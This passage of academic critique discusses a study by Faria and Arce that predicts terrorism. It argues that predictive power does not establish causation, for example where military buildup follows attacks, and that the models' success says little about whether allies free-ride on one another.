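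The result for development aid does not necessarily contradict Azam and Thelen's finding that aid reduces attacks from recipient countries. A policy can have a real effect and still add little to a forecast, for example if the effect is small compared with other causes of terrorism.

The main objection is that prediction does not establish cause. Faria and Arce consider it an advantage that the method can identify useful predictors even when terrorism also affects them. But a country that suffers many attacks may build up its forces in response, and its military strength would then help to predict terrorism without having attracted any. The models Faria and Arce mention also concern why terrorism occurs and whom it targets, so how well those models do is little evidence of whether allies free-ride on one another.
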